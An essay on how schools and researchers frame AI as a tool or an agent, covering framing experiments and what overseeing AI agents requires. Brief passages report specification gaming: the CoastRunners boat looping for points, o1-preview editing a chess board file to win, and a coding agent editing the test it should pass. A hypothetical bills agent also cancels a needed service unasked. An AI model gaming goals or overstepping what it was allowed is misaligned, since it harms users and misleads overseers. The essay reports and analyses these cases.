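UNESCO's 2024 framework for students has 12 competencies in four strands: a human-centred mindset, ethics, AI techniques and system design. The first strand moves from human agency to human accountability, then to citizenship. The emphasis is on people staying in charge and answering for what AI does, which is the claim about responsibility rather than the one about behavior.

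The word "agent" was in school materials well before chatbots. In 2019 AI4K12, an American initiative that writes guidelines for teaching AI, summed up the subject as Five Big Ideas: perception, representation and reasoning, learning, natural interaction, and societal impact. The second idea is that agents keep representations of the world and use them to reason. This follows the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which treats AI as the study of agents. The OECD and the European Union cite the same textbook several times, including for the statement that AI is not human, and list the Five Big Ideas among their influences. So their drafters could have used "agent" as an ordinary technical term.

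However, the textbook sense of "agent" covers anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, even a thermostat. A child who learned the Five Big Ideas would know the word but wouldn't necessarily expect an agent to find its own way round an obstacle.

More recent American priorities begin by teaching that AI is a tool. *AI Learning Priorities for All K-12 Students* (CSTA and AI4K12, 2025) came out of a two-day meeting that AI4K12 held with the Computer Science Teachers Association (CSTA) in February 2025 to help the association revise the standards that most states use as a source for their own. Under these priorities, children from kindergarten to second grade should learn that AI is "a tool created by humans", and that its purpose is to make decisions or produce things such as images. This conflicts with Harari's view that making decisions is exactly what separates AI from tools.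 However, the statement appears under a heading about the human role in creating AI, so its main point is probably that humans created AI.

The outcomes become more open-ended as students get older. In grades 3 to 5, children compare how well humans and AI can recognize emotions or be a friend, among other things. In grades 9 to 12, students debate how human and artificial intelligence, sentience, rights and responsibilities differ, or should differ. They also analyze the risks and benefits of using AI for particular tasks, both when AI fully automates a process and when a human stays in the loop. This last outcome fits agents better than almost anything in the AILit Framework, though it doesn't name them. The CSTA and AI4K12 do name agents in the introduction, where they list the existential risks agents pose among the issues raised by advances in AI. A teacher could learn from this that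 agents might pose existential risks, but not that an agent might delete all of a user's email.

People at the meeting disagreed about whether to say that computers "learn". Some worried that young children would confuse machine learning with human learning, while others pointed out that everyone in the field uses the word. The report uses the word but asks teachers to take care not to anthropomorphize AI. This guidance is less strict than the AILit Framework's advanced expectation and may be easier to follow, since a teacher who avoids "learns" has to find another way to explain machine learning.

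A 2023 report by the US Department of Education, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Teaching and Learning*, offered teachers a comparison that fits AI agents well. The department wanted AI in education to be more like an electric bike than a robot vacuum. The rider of an electric bike stays aware and in control while the motor saves effort, whereas a robot vacuum does the job without its owner. One of the report's several definitions of AI was a method that acts independently towards a goal, so the department recognized both kinds of system and recommended the kind that people control. That is sensible advice for a classroom, but many people will also use AI that works unsupervised, and they'll need to know what it does when they aren't watching.

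Utah is unusual in presenting AI as both a tool and an agent. *AI In Education* (2026), a first draft of changes to the Utah State Board of Education's AI framework, includes the guiding principle that "AI is a tool inside and outside of the classroom". It also says that teachers and students need to understand how agentic AI operates and how to use it appropriately with a human in the loop. The glossary defines agentic AI as an independent system that acts on behalf of a user to achieve a goal with minimal human intervention.

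The two statements are compatible if "tool" means that people remain responsible, but harder to reconcile if it means that the user chooses the steps. Minimal human intervention is also in some tension with a human in the loop, which USBE defines as people guiding, correcting or validating what AI produces. Presumably students are meant to add the supervision that the product was designed to work without, but the draft doesn't explain how.

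The passage belongs to a section on prohibited uses that diminish the agency of students and teachers, and it covers any AI system that takes over their decisions or mental effort. Its placement suggests that the board was worried about this loss of agency. The typical case would be a student whose agent does the homework. That agent may follow its instructions perfectly, so the problem is different from an agent doing something the student never wanted.

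### In the classroom

Many lessons begin with the mistakes AI makes. *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026), an Associated Press report from August, describes a training session for teachers and principals in Charleston, South Carolina. The instructor, Amanda Bickerstaff, who runs an organization called AI for Education, asked an AI tool for a map of the world. The map labeled Mali "Mail", Egypt "Sopth" and Libya "Africa". Bickerstaff recommended it to anyone who wants to stop children from trusting such tools too much.

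Charleston's school district, which has 50,000 students, wrote its own AI policy because South Carolina is not among the 37 states with official guidance. In focus groups, the district found that students were using AI everywhere and teaching themselves how. Its new course for middle and high schoolers covers familiar situations, such as asking a chatbot for help with a research paper. According to the longer version of the Associated Press report, the course teaches students that the chatbot may confidently cite studies that don't exist and that they should always verify facts.

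In one activity in the CSTA and AI4K12 report, younger children build a "small language model" from a popular children's book, without a computer. The activity gives them a rough idea of how a large model works and why its output is sometimes wrong.

Lessons like these teach students to doubt what AI tells them, which suits the chatbots most students use. A comparable lesson about agents would teach that an agent may do the wrong thing, and that its report of what it did may also be wrong. A teacher could demonstrate this almost as easily as the map, by giving an agent a vague errand in a practice account and having the class check the account afterwards.

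A lesson built on AI's mistakes can also go out of date, as AI Puzzlers did. A class that learned to distrust AI because it couldn't spell Egypt may start trusting it again when a newer product can. Rebecca Winthrop of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told the Associated Press that good AI literacy "includes knowing when not to use it", which is a more durable test. The AILit Framework contains the same idea, and Rowe says refusing to use AI can be a responsible and informed choice.

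### Why educators call AI a tool

Educators who prefer the tool framing have three main reasons, and concern about over-trust comes up most in classrooms. If a child thinks a chatbot understands her question, she may assume it also knows when it is wrong. Once she thinks of it as a tool that continues patterns in data, a confident mistake is less surprising and she has more reason to check its answers. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability*, published by Brookings, adds that realistic voices, named personas and emotional language make people see AI as more human and trust it more. Describing AI plainly might counteract some of that effect.

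This argument's weak point is that people trust tools too. Few people check a calculator's answers, and drivers have followed satnavs into rivers. In Charleston, the instructor already called AI a tool but still needed the map to show that it was unreliable. The useful lesson was that AI makes mistakes, which a teacher could explain equally well while calling it an assistant or an agent.

The AILit Framework discusses attachment to AI companions at greater length than any other reason. The OECD and the European Union warn that some teenagers have chosen a companion over a person for a serious conversation, or have shared private things with one. They worry that companions give harmful advice, and that young people who talk to companions instead of each other will miss out on basic social skills. Teaching that AI is not human and can't have a real relationship is meant to protect young people.

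This reason is about feelings, so the claim that AI has none is directly relevant, but many young people may already know it. Magid (2026), in *AI Isn't Human, But It Can Feel as Though It Is*, writes that nearly everyone who uses such services knows they are talking to a machine, but that "knowing and feeling are not the same thing". Magid, who runs the online-safety organization ConnectSafely, admits that even adults who know the technology well aren't immune to the feeling. The children who told researchers that a chatbot was a program and then asked for its favorite color fit this description. If Magid is right, lessons on what AI is may help lonely teenagers less than lessons on how companies design companions to keep them talking. The AILit Framework also includes a lesson on such design, in which learners study screenshots for tricks such as "streak" counts and overly agreeable replies.

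The remaining reason is responsibility. The Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British charity that produces computing lessons, argued in a 2023 blog post, *How anthropomorphism hinders AI education*, that if a teacher says AI learns or sees, pupils picture a machine doing these things by itself and lose sight of the people who chose the data and built the system. The foundation therefore advises against "AI learns" and suggests phrases like "AI applications are designed to" or "AI developers build applications that". It also prefers "detect" and "pattern match" to "see" and "recognize".

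I think this is the best of the three reasons, because it changes whom pupils ask when something goes wrong. If a face recognition system works badly for some groups, pupils who hear that "the developers tested it mostly on white faces" know what to demand, while "the AI is racist" leaves them with nothing more to ask. The Brookings article similarly objects to the word "hallucination", because people use it for errors that have quite different causes and need different remedies. These causes include missing source material, unclear prompts and manipulated training data.

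The recommended phrases work less well when a system does something nobody planned. For example, it would be misleading to say that a coding agent "is designed to" edit the test it was supposed to pass, since its developers would much rather it didn't. It would be more accurate to say that they trained it in a way that made this likely. This wording still acknowledges the developers' role, but doesn't imply that someone wanted everything an AI system does.

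The educators' caution about language does help with agents in at least one respect. *A New Year's resolution for everyone*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, objects to reports that ChatGPT "admitted" a mistake. EPIC explains that when someone asks a chatbot what went wrong, it produces text that resembles an error analysis, which is not the same as looking back on what it did. If the woman asks her agent why it took the voucher, she may get a fluent apology and a plausible reason, but she would still have to open the sent folder to find out what it told the airline.

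## What happens to beliefs and behaviour when AI is called a tool

Harari fears that the word "tool" makes people complacent about AI, while many educators hope that it makes pupils more careful. Both assume that the word changes what people think. An experiment to test this should include at least one group that gets no description of AI. Otherwise, if people told that AI is a tool see less of a mind in it than people told that it is a friend, the "friend" description may have caused the whole difference.

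### Three videos about language models

In November 2024, Chen, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 470 American adults who knew little about AI to watch no video or one of three videos presenting large language models as machines, tools or companions. They reported the results in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026). The videos all lasted less than five minutes and shared a narrator, a structure and a section on how the models learn from data. The machine video also explained how a model predicts the next word. The tool video listed uses, such as summarizing text and practicing for interviews, and gave tips on writing requests. In the companion video, the narrator called the models social beings and compared talking to one with talking to a close friend who truly cares.

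Chen and colleagues based the videos on Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances. But the companion video went much further than the intentional stance, which doesn't require supposing that a system cares. None of the videos described an AI that carries out a task by itself, so the experiment didn't compare picturing AI as a tool with picturing it as an agent.

Afterwards, everyone rated language models on 40 capacities, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). The researchers used factor analysis to sort these into cognitive capacities (such as remembering things), emotional ones (such as feeling happy) and physiological ones. The table gives the average ratings.

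| Capacities | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |

The overall difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the companion video had mentioned, so its viewers had drawn some conclusions of their own.

The tool video did not detectably change these ratings. One reason may be that people who saw no video already thought language models felt almost nothing, so their emotional ratings had little room to fall. That can't explain the cognitive ratings, which were near the middle of the scale. Perhaps most people already thought of a chatbot roughly as the tool video described it. The effect may also have been too small to notice, since the researchers planned the study to detect medium-sized differences.

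The next table compares the tool video with no video. It includes a follow-up experiment on whether people accept a model's answers.

| What the tool video might change | Result compared with no video |
|---|---|
| Confidence in getting language models to do what one wants | Rose from 4.70 to 5.39 out of 7 |
| Belief that language models have mental capacities | No detectable change |
| Trust in what they produce | No reliable change |
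| How often people accept their answers | No reliable change (74.4% against 75.8%) |
| What people expect an agent to do unasked | Untested |
| What people let an agent do, and what they check afterwards | Untested |

The rise in confidence may have come from the tips rather than the word "tool". But the machine video, which gave no tips, also raised confidence, to 5.15, so explaining how the models work may have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether viewers became better at getting what they wanted.

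One tip was that a vague request usually gets a vague answer. This is good advice for a chatbot, but a vague request to an agent can lead to a very specific action, such as accepting a voucher. In another example from the video, a man asks for an email to his boss, finds "Hi Michael!" too casual and has the model write a more formal version. The woman with the cancelled flight pictured her agent much the same way. If the video made her more confident without changing that picture, she might supervise the agent less.

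People who watched the tool video also trusted the models' output more than people who watched the companion video did (4.77 against 4.31). Educators who call AI a tool to prevent over-trust would hope for the opposite. But neither group differed reliably from people who watched no video, so the result doesn't show that the tool framing creates too much trust.

### Accepting wrong answers

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a task. Each participant answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. They could see an answer and a short explanation from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One response included the claims that diving was possible, that the Jamaican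 government had completely banned it, and that tour companies offered it.

Participants agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had watched. Agreement fell from 85% when Theta was consistent to 62% when it wasn't. Participants noticed contradictions more readily than errors, which makes sense because the researchers had chosen questions that few people could answer.

The machine video made this drop larger. Its viewers agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory answers, not far above the 50% that guessing would produce. The tool video had no such effect. This fits the experiment by Kieras and Bovair, in which people who knew how a device worked were better at diagnosing its faults. A teacher who wants pupils to notice AI's mistakes may do better to explain how it produces an answer than what it is for.

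Some participants rated the models' mental capacities before the task with Theta and others afterwards. Among those who had watched the tool video, the average cognitive rating was 5.33 before the task and 4.79 after it. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but it suggests that eight unreliable answers can lower people's opinion of a model's abilities even when a video calling it a tool does not.

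### Autonomy without feelings

Anyone who teaches people about agents has to explain that an agent can pursue a goal without feeling anything. The video experiments suggest this could be difficult, because people who credited language models with intentions also tended to credit them with feelings. In the factor analysis, "having intentions" and "having free will" fell into the emotional group, while "reasoning about things" fell into the cognitive one. Someone who hears that an agent has a goal may therefore conclude that it has feelings too.

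Pauketat and colleagues tested this more directly in their four experiments. Participants read about Corion, a hypothetical assistant that does calculations and looks up information. In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, then decided to stop doing math and read about wind instead. In the non-autonomous version, it stayed off until someone turned it on. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze, and the non-sentient one felt nothing. In the first two experiments, all participants also read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

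The first experiment, with 254 people, varied only autonomy. The description didn't say whether Corion could feel, but people who read about the autonomous Corion rated its sentience about 30 points higher on a 100-point scale. The groups' averages were 1.30 standard deviations apart, a very large effect for a psychology experiment. The second experiment, with 256 people, varied only sentience, and people rated the sentient Corion about 37 points higher on autonomy.

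In the third and fourth experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, every participant learned both whether Corion was autonomous and whether it was sentient. Autonomy had only a small effect on perceived sentience, accounting for about 2% of the variation in the ratings after allowing for what people had read about sentience. People evidently assume that an AI that acts for itself also feels, but they mostly drop the assumption when someone tells them otherwise. A lesson on agents therefore needs to cover both autonomy and sentience, because telling pupils only that AI has no feelings doesn't tell them what an agent might do.

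Autonomy and sentience also had different effects on how people felt about AI.

| Reaction | Describing Corion as autonomous | Describing Corion as sentient |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing a mind in Corion | Rose | Rose much more |
| Moral consideration for AI | Rose slightly | Usually rose somewhat more |
| Seeing AI as a threat | Rose slightly in all three experiments that varied autonomy | Rose in one experiment out of three |
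| Support for banning advanced AI | No effect | Up in one experiment, down in another, unchanged in the third |

People find autonomous AI more threatening, but this may not make them more careful when they use it. The effect was small, with an effect size of 0.28 in the first experiment and less than 1% of the variation explained in the largest. The questions were also about AI in general, such as whether it may harm future generations, and someone can worry about that and still give an agent full access to her inbox.

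Corion was more autonomous than most agents people use, because it dropped its assigned work for a goal of its own. An email agent that chooses how to pursue a refund is less independent, so people who read an accurate description of it might be less likely to imagine that it can feel. Pauketat and colleagues didn't test such a description.

### Metaphors and wording

Researchers were studying the effects of such descriptions before ChatGPT. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) had people plan a vacation with what they thought was a chatbot but was actually one of five customer-support workers. The workers didn't know how the researchers had described the bot to participants. Using people let the researchers study a very capable "chatbot" years before one existed.

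The first study split 140 participants into five groups. Four groups read that the bot was modeled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a trained professional travel assistant or a shrewd travel executive, and the fifth got no metaphor. The toddler and teenager groups predicted that the bot would be less usable (2.41 out of 5) than the professional and executive groups did (3.10). After using it, the toddler and teenager groups rated it as more usable (4.02 against 3.58) and were more eager to keep using it (4.25 against 3.42).

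Khadpe and colleagues explain this with contrast theory, which holds that people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of what they expected. In another of their studies, people were more interested in trying a bot when it was described with a metaphor that suggested competence. A company therefore has a reason to describe its bot as a professional, even if users would end up happier with a bot described as a toddler.

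People given no metaphor expected a usability of 2.99, close to what people given the professional or executive metaphor expected. So the metaphors mattered mainly when they contradicted what people already assumed. The same may be true of the videos, since the companion video differed most from what people already thought of language models, and people may have learned little from the tool video.

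The researchers did not test "tool" as a metaphor. If the word leads people to expect little, contrast theory implies that a capable agent will pleasantly surprise them. They might then check its work less, but the researchers measured satisfaction and cooperation, not how closely people checked the bot's work.

More recent research suggests that wording alone has little immediate effect. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 718 American adults read seven or eight pages of articles explaining language models or recommendation systems. The researchers had edited the articles into two versions. In one, nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Recommendation systems were described either as "smart engines" that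 make predictions or as sets of algorithms that companies use to make predictions. The second description is close to the tool framing, because the company is the one acting.

Participants answered questions before and after reading, including whether humans might lose control of AI and whether the user, the developer or the AI was most responsible for various harms. The researchers used Bayes factors to compare the two versions on 13 measures. A Bayes factor shows how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another, so it can provide evidence that an effect is absent or tiny, which an ordinary significance test can't. The evidence favored no difference between the versions on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the thirteenth. For the articles on language models alone, the evidence clearly favored no difference on only seven measures, and it was inconclusive on loss of control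 and on the AI's own responsibility.

A further 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing, so a single reading session can change people's minds. The articles' claims seem to have mattered more than whether they used humanlike language. Hou and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Nanna Inie and colleagues, in which anthropomorphic language had no overall effect on trust.

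The companion video differed in content as well as wording, because it also told viewers that language models have empathy and compassion, so it isn't really an exception. Likewise, replacing "AI thinks" with "AI processes" in a textbook probably won't change readers' views much by itself, but telling them that a coding agent may edit a test to make it pass might.

People can also learn a fact about an AI system without changing their general opinion of it. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, showed 270 Reddit users an assistant that displayed either one function or three. Those who saw three thought it could do more kinds of things, but they didn't reliably rate it as more intelligent, humanlike or trustworthy. Users who read a list of an agent's powers may likewise learn what it can do without becoming warier of it.

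### Blame

One reason for calling AI a tool is to keep responsibility with people. It is unclear whether the word has this effect, but what the AI does affects whom people blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told British and American participants about an AI that hacked bank accounts to make money. They varied who chose the goal of making money and who chose hacking as the means. Between 52 and 56 people read each version, then separately rated how much the user and the AI were to blame, from 0 to 100.

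| Who chose what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the means | 87 | 47 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the means | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both | 49 | 73 |

Most of the blame moved once the AI chose the means, as AI agents ordinarily do. Whether the AI also chose the goal made almost no further difference. Paul, the AI professional who said that an AI "just doing as it was told" couldn't be an agent of evil, reasoned similarly. People seem to infer who is responsible from who decided what to do, so they may stop believing that users are responsible for an AI system once they see it making decisions.

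They still didn't treat the AI quite like a person. When the researchers reversed the roles, so that an AI asked a human to make money and the human decided to hack the accounts, the human's blame averaged 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same decision.

In another version, the AI's developer had failed to run security tests before releasing it. Participants considered the developer a major cause of the losses. They judged the user less harshly than when the story didn't mention a developer, but their view of the AI hardly changed. Educators who want pupils to ask about developers might welcome the blame placed on the developer, but participants partly shifted that blame from the user.

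Explaining how an agent is built may have a similar side effect. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as a language model that planned the hacking and a separate component that carried it out, participants' blame of a user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28. The user's request was the same, but participants had more things to blame. Anyone teaching scaffolds and tool calls might need to state what the user is still responsible for.

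These ratings may not predict what people think the law should do, because people can be angry with an AI system and still want a company to pay for the damage. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, distinguishes moral blame from financial responsibility. It cites a survey in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

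Carro and Lagnado varied what the AI did but not what it was called, so they can't say whether the word "tool" would have kept more blame on the user. Their participants were also judging a stranger. The woman whose agent accepts a voucher may blame the agent more readily than an onlooker would, or she may blame herself for a careless request.

### From chatbots to agents

Nobody in these experiments gave an AI system access to anything of their own. Theta only answered questions, Corion was fictional, and a person played the travel bot. The experiments therefore don't show that calling AI a tool makes people complacent about agents, as Harari fears, or careful with them, as educators hope.

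Ratings of mental capacities are a poor substitute for such evidence. A person can deny that an email agent has intentions and still expect it to accept a voucher, or believe it has intentions and never think to check what it does. The tool video also did not include the claim that AI does only what its user makes it do. Whether people infer this from the word "tool" is an open question, and it matters more for oversight than whether they think a language model can feel happy.

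The closest thing to a test of oversight is an experiment in which managers looked for errors in documents. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference on average between documents labeled as the work of an "AI tool" and identical ones labeled as the work of an "AI employee". The label did matter at firms that already listed AI agents on their organizational charts. But every document had a label, so even at those firms the experiment can't show whether "tool" makes managers more careful than no label would.

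The participants were also adults, mostly Americans recruited online. Chen and colleagues chose people with little knowledge or experience of AI, who may be easier to influence than people who use it every day. Children might be easier still to influence, or they might pay more attention to how Alexa behaves at home than to what a teacher calls it. Participants in the video and reading experiments saw one description and answered questions in the same session, whereas a pupil may hear for years that AI is a tool, from teachers who also decide how the class uses it.

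## What overseeing an AI agent requires and where users go wrong

The framing experiments measured what people think of AI, but someone who connects an agent to her email also has to oversee it. Researchers and companies have begun to record how people oversee real agents. Their results are easier to judge once we know what oversight involves.

### Six tasks

Oversight begins before an agent takes its first step and may go on for weeks after its last. It consists of roughly six tasks:

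1. State the goal, along with anything the agent must not do or change on the way to it.
2. Grant access to the accounts, files and functions that the agent needs, and no others.
3. Follow progress closely enough to know what the agent has done and what it is about to do.
4. Step in when something goes wrong, by pausing the agent, correcting it or taking over.
5. Check the effects in the world as well as the agent's final report.
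6. Undo any harm, or limit it if nobody can undo it.

A person using a chatbot mostly has to do the first task and a simple version of the fifth, which is to check the answer, but someone using an agent may have to do all six within an hour.

Suppose a man asks an agent to "cut our monthly bills" and connects it to his email, bank account and saved passwords. An hour later, the agent accurately reports that it has brought the total down from $1,140 to $930 by finding home insurance for $60 less, an energy plan for $45 less and a broadband deal for $35 less, and by cancelling $70 of unused subscriptions.

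But the insurance is cheaper because the deductible went up from $500 to $5,000. The old energy company charges $150 for leaving early. The new broadband is too slow for his wife's video calls. One of the subscriptions paid for the alarm pendant his mother wears in case she falls. She had never pressed it, so in the records it looked much like an unused gym membership.

| Task | What he would notice from the report | What needed checking |
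|---|---|---|
| State the goal and its limits | The bills fell, as he asked | Whether the agent knew what had to stay the same, such as the insurance cover |
| Grant access | Nothing | Whether it could sign and cancel contracts or only read bills, and what else the saved passwords opened |
| Follow progress | Four changes, all complete | The list of planned changes, and why the agent counted the pendant as unused |
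| Step in | Nothing | Whether he could pause it before it signed anything, and what a pause would leave half done |
| Check the effects | The savings add up to $210 | The new policy, the next bank statement, and whether the pendant still works |
| Undo harm | Nothing seems to need undoing | How long he has to cancel each new contract, and whether the old ones are still on offer |

By the time he reads the report, it is too late for the first four tasks. He can still do the last two, but the report gives him no reason to.

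### What European law expects of an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers some of the same ground. It applies to high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems used in education or employment. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anything unexpected
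- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

People could easily forget one detail in the last item, which is that a stop button is only useful if somebody has worked out what stopping will leave behind. If the man stopped his agent after it had cancelled the old insurance but before it had bought the new policy, his house would be uninsured.

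The five capacities fit the later oversight tasks fairly well but leave out stating a goal and limiting access. The omission makes sense for software that ranks job applicants, because its purpose is set before oversight begins. A general-purpose agent gets a new purpose with every request, often from the person who has to oversee it. Reversing an output is also easier than reversing an effect. A recruiter can put a rejected applicant back on the list, but the man can't make an energy company bring back a plan it no longer sells.

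No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues, but the EU postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, an agent that manages household bills probably won't count as high-risk.

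### Why goals are hard to state

The man got the lower bills he asked for. AI researchers use the term "specification gaming" for cases where a system meets the wording of a goal but misses its purpose.

In a classic case from 2016, OpenAI trained an AI to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a boat that collected points would also finish the race. Instead, the AI found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored about 20% higher than human players.

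The boat learned its trick from points over many games, but agents built on language models can do something similar when given a goal in one sentence. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, told several of these agents to win against a strong chess engine and let them run commands on the computer that hosted the game. It didn't say they had to win by playing better chess. In some runs, OpenAI's o1-preview edited the file that recorded where the pieces stood, which left the engine in a hopeless position.

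People leave most of what they want out of their instructions because other people can fill it in. They also tend to replace what they want with something easier to measure, such as points or a monthly total. A more capable agent makes both habits riskier because it can find more ways to reach the stated goal, including some its user never thought to forbid.

One remedy is to write longer instructions, as experienced users do. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 16 professionals who had used agents extensively planned a project lasting several months and wrote two briefs for it, one for a human colleague and one for an AI. They had 20 minutes for each brief. The AI briefs averaged 346 words, about twice the average of 175 for the human briefs.

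The title refers to how the briefs differed. Participants gave the human colleague something like a compass, with a destination and plenty of freedom to find a route. The AI's brief was more like railway tracks, because participants prescribed exactly what it should produce, and many also told it which sources to use and when to stop and ask. One worried that an AI told only to "use a database" would choose a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would guess that something simple was better. Another assumed that an AI would "just steamroll right ahead".

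Petridis and colleagues sum up this last expectation by describing a tool with a tendency to "blindly execute". So people who know agents well can picture them as tools and still expect them to carry on when they should have stopped. This differs from expecting a tool to do nothing until somebody uses it.

However, no AI carried out the briefs, so the study can't show whether the railway tracks would have worked. The participants all came from the researchers' own institution, and other people may write very different briefs.

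A more basic problem with longer instructions is that users will leave out things they have forgotten. The man could have written "don't reduce our insurance cover", but he would hardly have written "don't cancel my mother's alarm" if he had forgotten that he was paying for it. A limit on a type of action, such as "cancel nothing without asking me", would have protected the alarm even if he didn't think of it. Several participants set limits of this kind. One told the AI not to begin a literature search until she had approved its search criteria.

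Software engineers often write such limits down once and reuse them. In *From Correctness to Collaboration*, Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025) analyzed 91 files of standing instructions for a coding agent at a large technology company. The files contained roughly 1,300 rules, many of them about code style and testing. Others told the agent to ask when it was unsure, or to present a plan for approval before acting.

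Two of the expectations they found are hard to satisfy together. Engineers wanted the agent to do strictly what they asked, but also to infer what they meant from the context. If an agent notices a second bug while fixing the first, the first expectation implies leaving it alone, while the second may imply fixing it. A human colleague faces the same choice, but usually knows the team well enough to guess what it would want.

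Dong and colleagues say coding AI has changed from a tool into a partner. The rules suggest that engineers treat it as both. An instruction to run a formatting program is much like a machine setting, while a manager might tell a new hire to ask for help when stuck or to learn from past mistakes. In separate interviews, the researchers asked 15 engineers to compare what they expected of an agent with what they expected of a junior developer.

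### Beginners with real agents

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) examined whether ordinary users could do with AI agents what the advertising promised. They reviewed 102 products marketed as AI agents and sorted the advertised uses into three kinds: operating other software, creating things such as slides, and providing research or advice. They then watched 31 people try two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator.

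Each participant attempted two of three tasks in an hour-long video call, thinking aloud for up to 20 minutes on each. The tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how best to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Most participants used chatbots often, but none had used an agent before.

They generally managed the tasks and liked the agents. Average usability scores ranged from about 70 to 91 out of 100, depending on the task and the agent. Even so, Shome and colleagues saw problems with nearly every part of oversight.

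Participants often didn't know how much detail to put in a request or what the agent would do with it. The researchers call this "prompt gambling": people hesitated to send a prompt because the agent might do a lot of unnecessary work. Some tried to limit the risk by asking for only the first step, but the agent treated that step as the whole task. Others wrote long, detailed requests to keep the agent from doing the wrong thing.

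Participants also misunderstood their own role. Operator sometimes asked them to take over its browser and sign in to Google Slides so it could continue. Some thought they were being asked to make the slides themselves, and one complained that Operator was "throwing the job back at me".

Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent because it looked like a bot. When an error occurred, Operator usually froze without showing an error message, and many participants didn't realize that it had failed. Some blamed their security settings or their own ignorance.

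Those who did want to step in weren't sure how. Both agents let users take over, but one participant said, "I'd like a pause button if it's going off the rails." Others worried that sending a message while Manus was working would make it lose its progress. Some participants valued Manus's detailed log of its actions, but others found it overwhelming and only wanted to see the result. When the agents unexpectedly made slides by writing code, participants who didn't know the method had trouble supervising it.

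A few users changed how they thought of the agent as they used it. One first treated it as needing step-by-step direction but ended up treating it "as if it were an administrative assistant". The later view probably better reflects how much the agent could do, but people often trust an administrative assistant with things they shouldn't yet trust to an agent.

The study had no comparison group, and its tasks were deliberately simple. Agents have improved since, and OpenAI has merged Operator into another product. Most failures involved an agent doing too little, such as freezing or repeating the same steps. Better models will have fixed some of these, but the bills agent failed by doing too much, and participants making slides had little chance to see that kind of failure. Users may learn less from an agent with fewer visible failures, because those failures prompt them to ask what the agent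 is doing.

Users can ask only about things they suspect. *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025) summarizes a 2025 study in which Michelle Brachman and colleagues had 24 employees of a large technology company search for information with an agentic chatbot. They separated what people know about the chatbot from what they want to know. This distinction matters for explanations that appear only on request. The man with the bills might ask how the agent chose his energy plan, but he wouldn't ask why it counted the pendant as unused unless he already knew that it had.

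Oversight is harder when several agents work together. Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Microsoft employees who build multi-agent tools for *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*. The employees pictured the agents as a team, with roles such as assistant and reviewer. This picture helps people understand who does what, but the employees described errors that spread from one agent to the next and agents that got stuck in loops.

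If one agent had labeled the pendant "unused" and passed its list to another, the second would have received the label without the evidence behind it. Human teams make the same mistake, but someone on a human team may know that the boss's mother lives alone and could mention it.

### How often people approve, watch and interrupt

The best data on everyday oversight come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. People who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

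Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary.

This is plausible, but the figures would look similar even if experienced users were no more watchful than new ones. Someone who approves every action can refuse one, so they have less need to interrupt. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been different from the start.

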